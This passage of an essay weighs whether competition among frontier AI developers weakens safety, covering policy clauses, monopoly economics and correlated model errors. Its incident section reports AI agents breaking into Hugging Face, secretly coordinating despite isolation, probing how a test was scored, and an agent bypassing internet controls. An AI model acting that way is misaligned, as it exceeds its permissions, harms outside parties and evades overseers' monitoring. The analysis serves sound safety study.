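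A reasonable argument for the clause is that if attackers can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict limits on OpenAI's model will inconvenience honest users and stop few attackers. The clause also applies only after a rival has released its model, so OpenAI cannot use it merely because it fears that a rival will release first.

The conditions may still allow a large drop in safety. Suppose that OpenAI protects a model at level 8 on a scale of 10, and a rival releases a similar one at level 3. OpenAI could drop to level 4 and remain the more protective of the two. A third company with the same policy could do the same. Each could argue that it had added little to the danger from the rival's release, although together they might have added a lot. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it met the conditions, since an internal group recommends safeguards and the company's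 leaders make the decision. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it changed this policy so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

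A close rival is therefore enough to release Anthropic from its pledge, even if that rival is very careful, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only if the rival is careless. The difference matters because frontier developers usually have close rivals. By the end of June, OpenAI and Anthropic were too close for Epoch AI to rank, so neither had a significant lead by that measure.

According to Semafor's headline, Anthropic made the change to avoid slowing down. That is a natural reading, but Anthropic could also have made it out of a sincere belief that pausing alone does little good. In Gan's model, one developer that almost stops reduces risk by about a quarter as much as a common rule would. This favors a common rule, but it doesn't justify refusing to pause alone, because a quarter of a large reduction may still be worthwhile.

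These clauses are good evidence that competition affects what companies are willing to promise. They are weaker evidence about what companies do, because a company can keep stronger safeguards than its policy requires.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

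OpenAI did not catch the intrusion when it happened, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that its monitoring had not covered every test and training run in which models used tools. Pressure to move quickly may have contributed to that gap, but so may a failure to foresee what the agents could do, which could also happen at a company with no rivals.

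OpenAI then slowed down in several ways. It first stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, and restarted the work as it made each part safer. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI says the security work caused great cost and delay, and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it checks.

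A second concern was Astra, a new model that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model at that level could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The *Preparedness Framework* already required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI may have been the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks.

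OpenAI slowed down under intense competition, although its closest rival, Anthropic, had not publicly agreed to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. This is evidence against the strongest version of the racing argument, that no developer ever slows down alone.

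The pause was also limited. It lasted two weeks, less than a third of the seven weeks a model typically spends at the top of Epoch AI's index. OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra where it judged that the work met its new security rules. It began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after first raising the possibility of a Critical rating.

OpenAI's reasons for adding the new safeguards are not fully clear. The company told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), but in its announcement it named the attack as one of two developments behind them. The company was also preparing for an expected stock-market listing and dealing with a voluntary government review.

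Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left if it hadn't paused. Several senior safety staff had already left. If Freedman is right, competition for researchers gave OpenAI a reason to be careful despite the pressure to win customers quickly. A merger of all the developers would weaken this incentive to be careful, because researchers would have fewer other places to work.

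OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in a training run got past the controls on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with access to tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

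OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. Giving up a release is a bigger sacrifice than a two-week delay, so this is the strongest example of restraint in the record. But OpenAI could still sell the original Astra, which was less than a month old.

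Anthropic also held some work back, despite its revised policy and its position in mid-August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it disclosed that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused, for several weeks, the riskier reinforcement-learning environments in which its models practise tasks. This was more than its policy required of a company without a clear lead, though pausing some environments is a much narrower step than pausing development.

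### Do customers punish unsafe products?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that companies already have a commercial reason to be careful, because customers will not accept unsafe products. In September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

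The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra fits his argument quite well. Businesses increasingly let AI agents work inside their computer systems, and an agent that ignores the limits on its permissions is dangerous to the business that bought it. OpenAI would have had good reason to hold the model back even if it cared only about sales.

The other incidents of 2026 fit the argument badly, because the victims were not buying the products that harmed them. A test of OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face. A model Meta was developing hacked an outside organisation's system after a testing company set up the model's internet access wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to systems during testing, after someone mistakenly gave them an internet connection. A company's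 products can be safe for the people who buy them even if its tests endanger others.

Customers might still leave a company if news of an attack makes it look careless, but only if they hear the news, care enough about somebody else's loss to switch, and can find a safer supplier. In the summer of 2026, a safer supplier was hard to find. Axios reported that every major AI laboratory had disclosed recent cyber incidents, so a customer who left OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident would have found a similar problem at Anthropic or Meta.

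Customers can also push companies to cut safety, because they notice when a model is released two months late but don't see the attack on someone else that the delay prevented. Liability for harm to people who aren't customers would give the company its own reason to prevent such attacks.

### Missing comparisons

No frontier monopolist exists to compare these companies with. A single developer might have built better defences before testing hundreds of agents, since no rival would have gained from the delay. Or it might have run the same tests with the same faults and faced less criticism.

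The nearest substitute is OpenAI's own past. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for almost a year from March 2023. By April 2025, OpenAI had much closer rivals, and The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. This is consistent with competition leading companies to cut safety. But by then OpenAI was also releasing models more often and relying more on automated tests that could keep up, so the shorter reviews may have been worse, or they may have been just as thorough but faster.

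Most of the evidence about restraint also comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI decided which details of its pauses to publish, and only people inside the company can say how much work it would have done in those two weeks. Anthropic's account of its paused environments has the same weakness. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is more independent, but it covers one incident at one company.

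The incidents also make it hard to count how often companies protect safety or cut it. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause, and it drew close attention from journalists and politicians to what OpenAI did next. A list of pauses from 2026 is therefore partly a list of earlier safety failures, and a company that had secured its systems from the start might not appear on it. A company that cut its tests short and avoided an incident by luck would also be missing, because outsiders would have had no reason to look.

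## Does a dominant developer innovate less?

Competition may affect what developers invent as well as how carefully they release it. Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether a company innovates more with rivals or without them, partly because people use "monopoly" to mean different things.

### What a monopolist has to lose

Suppose a monopolist earns 60, and an innovation would raise its earnings to 100. It would gain only 40, because the new profit replaces the old one. An entrant that earned nothing before would gain the whole 100. If the innovation costs 70, only the entrant will pay for it. Economists call this the replacement effect, and it comes from Kenneth Arrow's *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

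Arrow compared a monopoly in which only the monopolist can invent with a competitive industry that pays royalties to an outside inventor. Suppose customers buy $100-p$ units at a price of $p$, and each unit costs 80 to make. The monopolist charges 90, sells 10 units and makes a profit of 100. The competitive firms charge 80, sell 20 units in total and make no profit. The table shows what a cheaper method of production would be worth in each case.

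| New cost per unit | Inventor's gain in the competitive industry | Monopolist's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 200 | 125 |
| 40 | 900 | 800 |

A monopolist always gains less from an innovation than an entrant would, but the difference can never exceed the monopolist's existing profit. The replacement effect therefore matters less for bigger inventions. If an innovation were worth 10,000, a monopolist already earning 60 would gain 9,940 from it, almost as much as an entrant. A developer that expected AGI to be worth far more than its current products would have little reason to delay AGI to protect those products.

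Arrow's claim is also narrower than people often assume, because he used "monopoly" to mean an industry that nobody else can enter. He considered a company with a temporary lead that newcomers could still overtake to be closer to competition. No frontier developer in 2026 is a monopolist in his sense, but a single project would be one if governments banned frontier training everywhere else.

Arrow studied cheaper ways of making an existing product. *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that his ranking can reverse when the innovation is a new product that customers can buy instead of the old one. In the paper's main model, a monopolist has a stronger incentive to innovate than a newcomer facing one rival if and only if the new product is of higher quality. A monopolist can set the prices of the old and new products together, while the newcomer has to compete with the seller of the old one.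 A better AI model is more like this case than like a cheaper way of making the same product.

### Why a large firm might innovate more

Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that innovators need some protection from competition. If rivals can copy an invention immediately, they drive its price down to the cost of production, and the inventor never recovers what it spent on research. He also thought that firms in competitive industries would have less money for research.

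In *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) point out that the argument about money holds only if investors are unwilling to fund good ideas. That seems unlikely for the leading AI companies, since outside investors bought $26 billion of Anthropic stock in one private purchase in November. Arrow accepted that size has a related advantage, because research is risky and a large corporation with many small projects can insure itself against the failure of any one.

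*Schumpeter's Vindication* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that defends large companies in this debate, cites an analysis of 95 studies that found a positive average effect of firm size on innovation. But size is different from market power. Google is very large but has strong rivals in AI, so evidence that large firms innovate more does not show that Google would innovate more without those rivals. ITIF's *Increased Market Concentration Does Not Equal Less Innovation* (2025) also argues that so-called monopolies in technology are at constant risk of being replaced, but Arrow would have called such an industry nearly competitive.

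In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery added that a monopolist may spend heavily on an innovation just to stop a newcomer from getting it. Suppose the monopolist earns 60 and a modest innovation would raise this to 65. If a newcomer gets the innovation, the two firms compete, and the monopolist earns 20 while the newcomer earns 25. The newcomer would pay up to 25 for the innovation. The monopolist would pay up to 45, because it would earn 65 with the innovation and 20 if the newcomer got it.

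If no newcomer existed, the same innovation would be worth only 5 to the monopolist. The threat of entry therefore makes it nine times as valuable, which is why Gilbert and Newbery's argument is compatible with Arrow's. However, outbidding newcomers does not always lead to better products, because the monopolist would pay up to 40 for the innovation even if it never used it, to keep its profit at 60 instead of 20.

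British evidence from the 1990s fits both arguments. Blundell, Griffith and Van Reenen found that industries that became more competitive went on to innovate more. Within each industry, though, firms with larger market shares tended to innovate more and gained more stock-market value from an innovation.

### The inverted U

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues tried to explain why competition might help innovation in some industries and hurt it in others. In their model, each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. Suppose a leader earns 100 and a firm that is behind earns nothing. Tougher competition reduces what each firm earns when they are level.

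| | Mild competition: level firms earn 40 each | Tough competition: level firms earn 10 each |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from pulling ahead of a level rival | 60 | 90 |
| Gain from catching up with a leader | 40 | 10 |

Tougher competition gives firms with similar technology more reason to innovate, because innovation lets them pull ahead of a rival that is cutting into their profits. This is the escape-competition effect. Tougher competition also discourages a firm that is behind from innovating, because it would face intense competition once it caught up. Aghion and colleagues call this the Schumpeterian effect.

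The overall effect of competition on innovation depends on how many industries are level. Level firms have little reason to innovate when competition is mild, so most industries stay level, and more competition would increase innovation. When competition is fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead, so most industries have a leader and a discouraged follower, and more competition would reduce innovation. As competition increases, innovation therefore rises and then falls, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

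Aghion and colleagues looked for this pattern in 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, from 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. To test whether competition caused the changes in innovation, they used reforms that affected industries at different times, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the opening of the European single market.

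They found the inverted U, with its peak at a profit margin of about 5 per cent. By their fitted curve, an industry with a 10 per cent margin would produce about 36 per cent fewer weighted patents than one at the peak, and an industry with no margin about 44 per cent fewer. The median industry was close to the peak, so many British industries were on each side.

Later results are mixed. Griffith and Van Reenen list studies from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France that support the inverted U, but a study of American firms found that competition reduced innovation, and a study of Spanish firms found that it increased innovation. They conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well and that the average effect of competition is more often positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the original paper, so this assessment is not independent.

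Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, is more cautious. In the preprint *Reanalysis of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), he also finds an inverted U, but the result depends on assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry. Gelman also worries that patents and profit margins are poor measures of innovation and competition, and that the original study compared them in the same year, even though research takes time to produce a patent.

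A government cannot use the curve to decide how many frontier developers to allow, because the curve describes profit margins and two firms can have thinner margins than five. The theory behind it is more useful. OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly level, so competition should push them to innovate, while a developer as far behind as xAI might be discouraged from innovating. But the theory fits AI badly in assuming that a leader never innovates because its follower would immediately copy the technology it had left behind. OpenAI's models have repeatedly replaced other OpenAI models at the top of Epoch AI's index. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a version of the theory in which leaders can get further ahead. In that version, competition can increase innovation, reduce it or produce an inverted U.

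### When Bell had to share its patents

AT&T dominated the American telephone system for most of the twentieth century. In 1956, AT&T and its subsidiaries, together called the Bell System, controlled 98 per cent of long-distance telephone facilities and made more than 90 per cent of telephone equipment. Their research laboratory, Bell Labs, was arguably the most innovative industrial laboratory in the world.

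The US government sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from its equipment maker, Western Electric. The Department of Defense, which relied on AT&T's research, lobbied for the company, and the case ended in January 1956 with a settlement, known as a consent decree, that let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return, AT&T had to stay out of every business except telecommunications and license all its existing patents without charging royalties. It had previously charged 1 to 6 per cent of the sales price. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all American patents in force.

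In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured follow-on innovation by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and field that had received the same number of earlier citations. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. Bell's patents received more than the others from 1955, after the company had offered to license them, until about 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

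Over five years, the decree increased follow-on innovation by 17 per cent. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 per cent among large, old companies. Bell itself built less on its own patents, but this decline was too small to cancel the gain. Patent citations are an imperfect measure because they don't show how valuable the new inventions were.

Innovation did not increase in telephone equipment, the market that the lawsuit was meant to open. Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones. A start-up could use Bell's patents to build a better telephone, but it had almost nobody to sell it to. The published version of the study (2020) also finds a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

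Defenders of large firms cite Bell Labs because a secure monopoly paid for research with no obvious use. Watzinger and colleagues credit its scientists with the transistor, the solar cell, information theory and the laser. Nobody knew in advance which research would improve telephones, and a company as large as Bell could hope to find a use for almost any discovery.

Critics of monopoly also cite Bell Labs, because many of its discoveries became more useful once other people could build on them. An official investigation in 1934 found that Bell used only 4,225 of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said that the lawsuit and the licensing that followed allowed the independent American semiconductor industry to start.

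Bell is a weak precedent for an unregulated AI monopoly. The government limited its profits to a set return on its investments, so it had less to gain from cutting research than an ordinary company. The decree is also weak evidence for breaking up a leading developer, because it made Bell share its technology but left the company whole. It is more relevant to proposals to make the leader sell its older model weights to rivals. Such sales may achieve little if the leader also controls how customers reach AI products. They could also spread dangerous capabilities, a problem that hardly arose with telephone patents.

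### One expensive training run or several?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Frontier AI has some of the features of one because training a model costs roughly the same however many people use it. Suppose a training run costs $10 billion and serving every customer costs another $20 billion. One developer would spend $30 billion in total. Four developers with equally good models would spend $60 billion between them, because they would pay for three extra training runs.

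If demand tripled, serving it would cost $60 billion. Four developers would then spend $100 billion and one would spend $70 billion, so the extra cost of having four would fall from 100 per cent to 43 per cent. Whether frontier AI becomes more of a natural monopoly therefore depends on whether training costs grow faster than demand. Customers would share the savings from a merger only if something, such as price regulation, made the single developer lower its prices.

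Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, list other pressures towards concentration, including scarce training data and competition for skilled staff. They add that most people want one assistant that does everything, so a small company with an excellent legal or medical model may struggle to reach customers, like the makers of independent telephones. They propose using software called a router to send each question to the most suitable model. Most of them work for Martian, which develops such routers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

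Several training runs are wasteful if they all test the same idea, but valuable if they test different ones. Suppose that five approaches to a problem each have a 20 per cent chance of working, independently of one another. The chance that at least one works is

$$1-0.8^5\approx 67\%$$

If five developers all try the same approach, the chance of success is still only 20 per cent, and they have paid for it five times. Having more developers helps only if they try different approaches. Quirke and colleagues complain that the leading companies all pursue ever-larger general models, which suggests that today's developers may differ less in their approaches than one would expect from their number.

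A single organisation could fund all five approaches. Arrow thought research should start with a wide variety of projects and drop the less promising ones as evidence accumulates. This works best when every team can see the others' results, which is easier inside one organisation than among rivals protecting their secrets.

The organisation's leaders might choose a favourite too early. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation described how the US Army bought aircraft before the Second World War. Companies built prototypes with their own money, and the Army flew them against one another. By the time Hitch wrote, the Air Force usually chose a winner from drawings and paid to develop only that design, though it sometimes kept two for very important programmes, such as the Atlas and Titan missiles. A government AI project could also keep competing teams,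 but it would have to protect them from officials who wanted to cut the cost.

Rivals can reduce duplication without merging. Felstead argues that sharing safety methods would spare developers from repeating one another's work and spread effective techniques faster. Sharing capability research would save money too, but it would reduce each developer's reward for a discovery. Even without an agreement, rivals learn from one another. Griffith and Van Reenen report that most studies find the benefits of this learning outweigh the waste from research done just to take rivals' customers.

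#### Buying a future rival

A leader can also remove competition by buying a company before it grows. In the example based on Gilbert and Newbery's argument, the monopolist would pay up to 45 for an innovation worth 25 to the newcomer, so both could gain from a sale at 35. Customers would lose the lower prices that competition would have brought.

The prospect of such a sale may encourage people to found companies. Griffith and Van Reenen observe that investors in start-ups now often expect to sell to a technology giant, whereas in the 1990s they hoped to list the company on the stock market. But founders who plan to sell have reason to build something the giant wants to own, which may add to its existing products rather than replace them. Frequent acquisitions could therefore make research less varied without changing the amount of it.

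### Would a dominant developer do more safety research?

The Bell decree affected both the rate of innovation, which is how much new technology appears, and its direction, which is what the technology is for. Other companies innovated more, while Bell moved its research towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter. Patent counts would not reveal a similar change of direction in AI, because a patent for making a model more capable counts the same as one for making it safer.

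A dominant developer has one clear reason to do more safety research: it would receive more of the benefit. In the first section's example, a disaster costs the world $1,000 billion, of which developers bear $50 billion. Suppose a research programme would reduce the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

| Who benefits | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| One of five equal developers | $10 million |
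| A single developer | $50 million |
| The whole world | $1 billion |

If the programme cost $30 million, the single developer would pay for it, but none of the five would pay for it alone. If it cost $100 million, even the single developer would refuse, although the world would gain ten times that amount. Arrow argued that private firms are especially likely to neglect basic research because other people use the results without paying. A merger reduces this problem among developers, but everybody else would still benefit without paying. Five separate developers would achieve as much as the merger if they shared the cost.

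Competing developers also have reason to invest in safety work that attracts customers, which seldom includes research into rare catastrophes. A single developer might therefore do more of that research than they would, but less to prevent everyday errors. Without a regulator, it might do little of either.

Quirke and colleagues blame concentration for weak safety incentives, but their explanation is mostly about competition. They argue that companies underreport risks and rush releases because each hopes to win nearly the whole market, which a secure monopolist would already have done.

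Aghion and colleagues treat more innovation as a benefit, as most economists do. People who think AI capabilities are advancing faster than safety research might welcome a monopolist that is slow to replace its own products. But the replacement effect offers them limited protection, because it gives a monopolist a strong reason to delay small improvements and hardly any reason to delay a system worth a hundred times its current profits, which may also be the most dangerous one it ever builds.

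## Do several independent developers make fewer mistakes than one?

Even if every developer wanted what is best for society and released a system only when it believed the benefits outweighed the dangers, developers would still sometimes approve a dangerous system or reject a good one. How often those errors affect the public depends on how many developers there are and on whether each can act alone.

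### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Sah and Stiglitz (1985; journal version 1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two ways of organising people who all make errors. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, separate firms judge the same projects, and a project goes ahead if any firm approves it. If each of $n$ reviewers approves a project with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, the chance that it goes ahead is

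$$\text{hierarchy: } p^n, \qquad \text{polyarchy: } 1-(1-p)^n$$

A polyarchy accepts more good projects than a hierarchy and also more bad ones. Suppose a reviewer approves 10 per cent of dangerous releases and 70 per cent of good ones.

| Arrangement | Chance that a dangerous system gets out | Chance that a good system gets out |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, one reviewer | 10% | 70% |
| One developer, two successive vetoes | 1% | 49% |
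| Five separate developers, one reviewer each | 41% | 99.8% |
| Five separate developers, two vetoes each | 4.9% | 96.5% |

The choice between the two forms depends on the proposals that two reviewers disagree about, because a polyarchy releases all of these and a hierarchy releases none. The reviewers disagree about a good proposal 42 per cent of the time ($2\times 0.7\times 0.3$) and about a dangerous one 18 per cent of the time. If half of all proposals are good, releasing the disputed ones is worthwhile unless a dangerous release does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a good release does good. If nine in ten are good, the limit rises to 21 times.

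Having many separate developers therefore suits reversible experiments, such as a new product feature, because withdrawing a bad one limits the harm. Vetoes are better for irreversible decisions, such as publishing the weights of a model that might help people build weapons. But vetoes also block good ideas. If five reviewers could each veto a release, only 17 per cent of good systems would be approved.

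Sah and Stiglitz note that real economies mix the two forms, since large firms compete with one another but are hierarchies inside. In the table, five developers with two vetoes each do better than a single reviewer on both counts, though they need ten reviewers instead of one. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, finds that pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies are usually inefficient.

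### The unilateralist's curse

The 41 per cent in the table is an example of the unilateralist's curse, a term from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any member of a group can take an action that affects everybody, the member who most overestimates its value acts. The group then acts too often, even if its members are all unselfish and unbiased. The paper's examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but one person who expected little harm was enough, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

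In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, nobody should act, but one person working alone will do so 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person acts rises to about 50 per cent with four people and 58 per cent with five.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies, one of which is for the members of the group to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may not be enough, because well-informed people still disagree, and sometimes the evidence is dangerous to share.

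Members can also demand stronger evidence before acting alone. Each should estimate the action's value assuming that all the others judged it harmful, because one member's decision changes the outcome only in that case. In one version of the model, where actions are worth zero on average, a member of a group of four should act only if its estimate is above 1.

This remedy makes separate developers look much better in the table's example. If reviewers' errors follow a bell curve, a developer that tightened its standard until it approved only 2 per cent of dangerous systems would still approve about 40 per cent of good ones. Five such developers would release 9.6 per cent of dangerous systems and 92 per cent of good ones. A single developer with the original standard releases about as many dangerous systems but only 70 per cent of good ones. Sah and Stiglitz find that firms in a polyarchy choose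 stricter standards than the reviewers in a hierarchy, because nobody will recheck their decisions and other firms have already rejected some of the projects they see. But those firms bear the losses from their own mistakes, and a developer that bears only a small part of the losses from a disaster has less reason to be strict.

The third remedy is to let the group decide. Members could follow the law, hold a majority vote or even let an arbitrarily chosen member decide, which would at least make errors no more common than if that member were alone. Members can still disagree about the facts as long as they accept the decision. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines.

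Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have gained that ability but thought the project too dangerous. A vote among frontier developers would be biased in the same way, because it would exclude anyone who refused to build frontier AI on safety grounds.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that defying the group has often been good for humanity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access presumably thought nobody should leak them. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession against their argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some extra defiance did them good. The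 objection is a good reason to protect whistleblowers, but a weaker defence of releasing a system that might cause a catastrophe, because one such mistake could outweigh all the benefits of earlier defiance.

### Why more developers are not like a larger jury

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, seems to favour having many decision-makers. If each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If five reviewers with the error rates above voted on each release, a majority would approve only 0.9 per cent of dangerous systems and 84 per cent of good ones. Both figures are better than those for two successive vetoes.

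The theorem does not apply to developers that act separately, because they do not vote, and larger numbers help only if the minority follows the majority's decision. Any one developer can release a system even if all the others disagree, so whether it is released depends on the most optimistic developer. With 25 developers, the chance that at least one releases a dangerous system rises to 93 per cent, although a majority would almost never approve it.

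A committee can also require more than a simple majority. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, study how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require, given the two kinds of error and the cost of reviewing. MacAskill's proposed international project would require a supermajority for its major decisions.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

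The figures so far assume that reviewers err independently. If all reviewers instead always reached the same judgement, every arrangement in the table would release 10 per cent of dangerous systems and 70 per cent of good ones. Five separate developers would be much safer than before, because none would release a system that the others would reject. Two successive vetoes would be ten times as likely to let a dangerous system through, because the second reviewer would repeat the first one's mistakes. For the same reason, a majority vote would be no better than a single reviewer.

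Identical judgements also raise the chance that all five developers approve the same dangerous system from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. If that happened, customers would have no safer supplier to turn to. In Choi and colleagues' release model, similar systems can also make rivals more likely to release early.

#### A better method that leads to worse results

Sharing a method can do harm even if the method is better than the ones it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a slightly more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it would have had an independent opinion about who was best.

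For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0, and the errors in ranking them follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the algorithm. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. Yet the two people hired are worth 12.36 in total when both firms use the algorithm, and 12.41 when both use their own evaluators.

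The loss in this example is tiny. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture (everyone relying on one method) does not seem to be a grave risk there. Neither paper considers catastrophes. If every developer relied on the same safety test, a single flaw in it could affect all their systems and do much more harm than a slightly worse hire.

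#### How similar are the models' errors?

Researchers have measured shared mistakes more often among AI models than among the companies that build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and also found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

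More recent models seem to have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent judges, where $n$ is the actual number and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation:

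$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}=\frac{3}{1+2\times 0.56}\approx 1.4$$

Two reviewers with this correlation would be much less useful than the table suggests. The chance that both wrongly approve a dangerous release would be

$$0.1^2+0.56\times 0.1\times 0.9\approx 0.06$$

or 6 per cent instead of 1. The second reviewer would still catch 40 per cent of the first one's mistakes, so it would be worth having.

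Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause of this similarity, but mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of it. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will appear to make the same error. This affects the best models most, because they make few real errors.

Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a vote among models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares the majority answer of 15 models with each model's own answer. The majority was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

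By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best models in its comparison, and correlations above 0.85 among eight weaker ones. How similar the leading models' errors are therefore seems to depend on the task and on how researchers measure errors. For example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, where an error is the forecast minus what happened. By this measure, two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question without considering it would have perfectly correlated errors.

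None of these studies measures whether developers' release decisions are wrong at the same time. People still make those decisions, and the companies differ in their staff, policies and commercial interests. But the models' errors can affect the decisions, because developers increasingly use automated tests to judge whether a system is safe. If companies use similar models to run those tests, they may all miss the same danger.

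### Can rivals catch one another's mistakes?

Rival developers can also look for faults in one another's models, and they have good reason to find them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with the tests they used on their own. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic looked for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests. OpenAI (2025) said such exchanges help ensure that models keep facing new and challenging tests.

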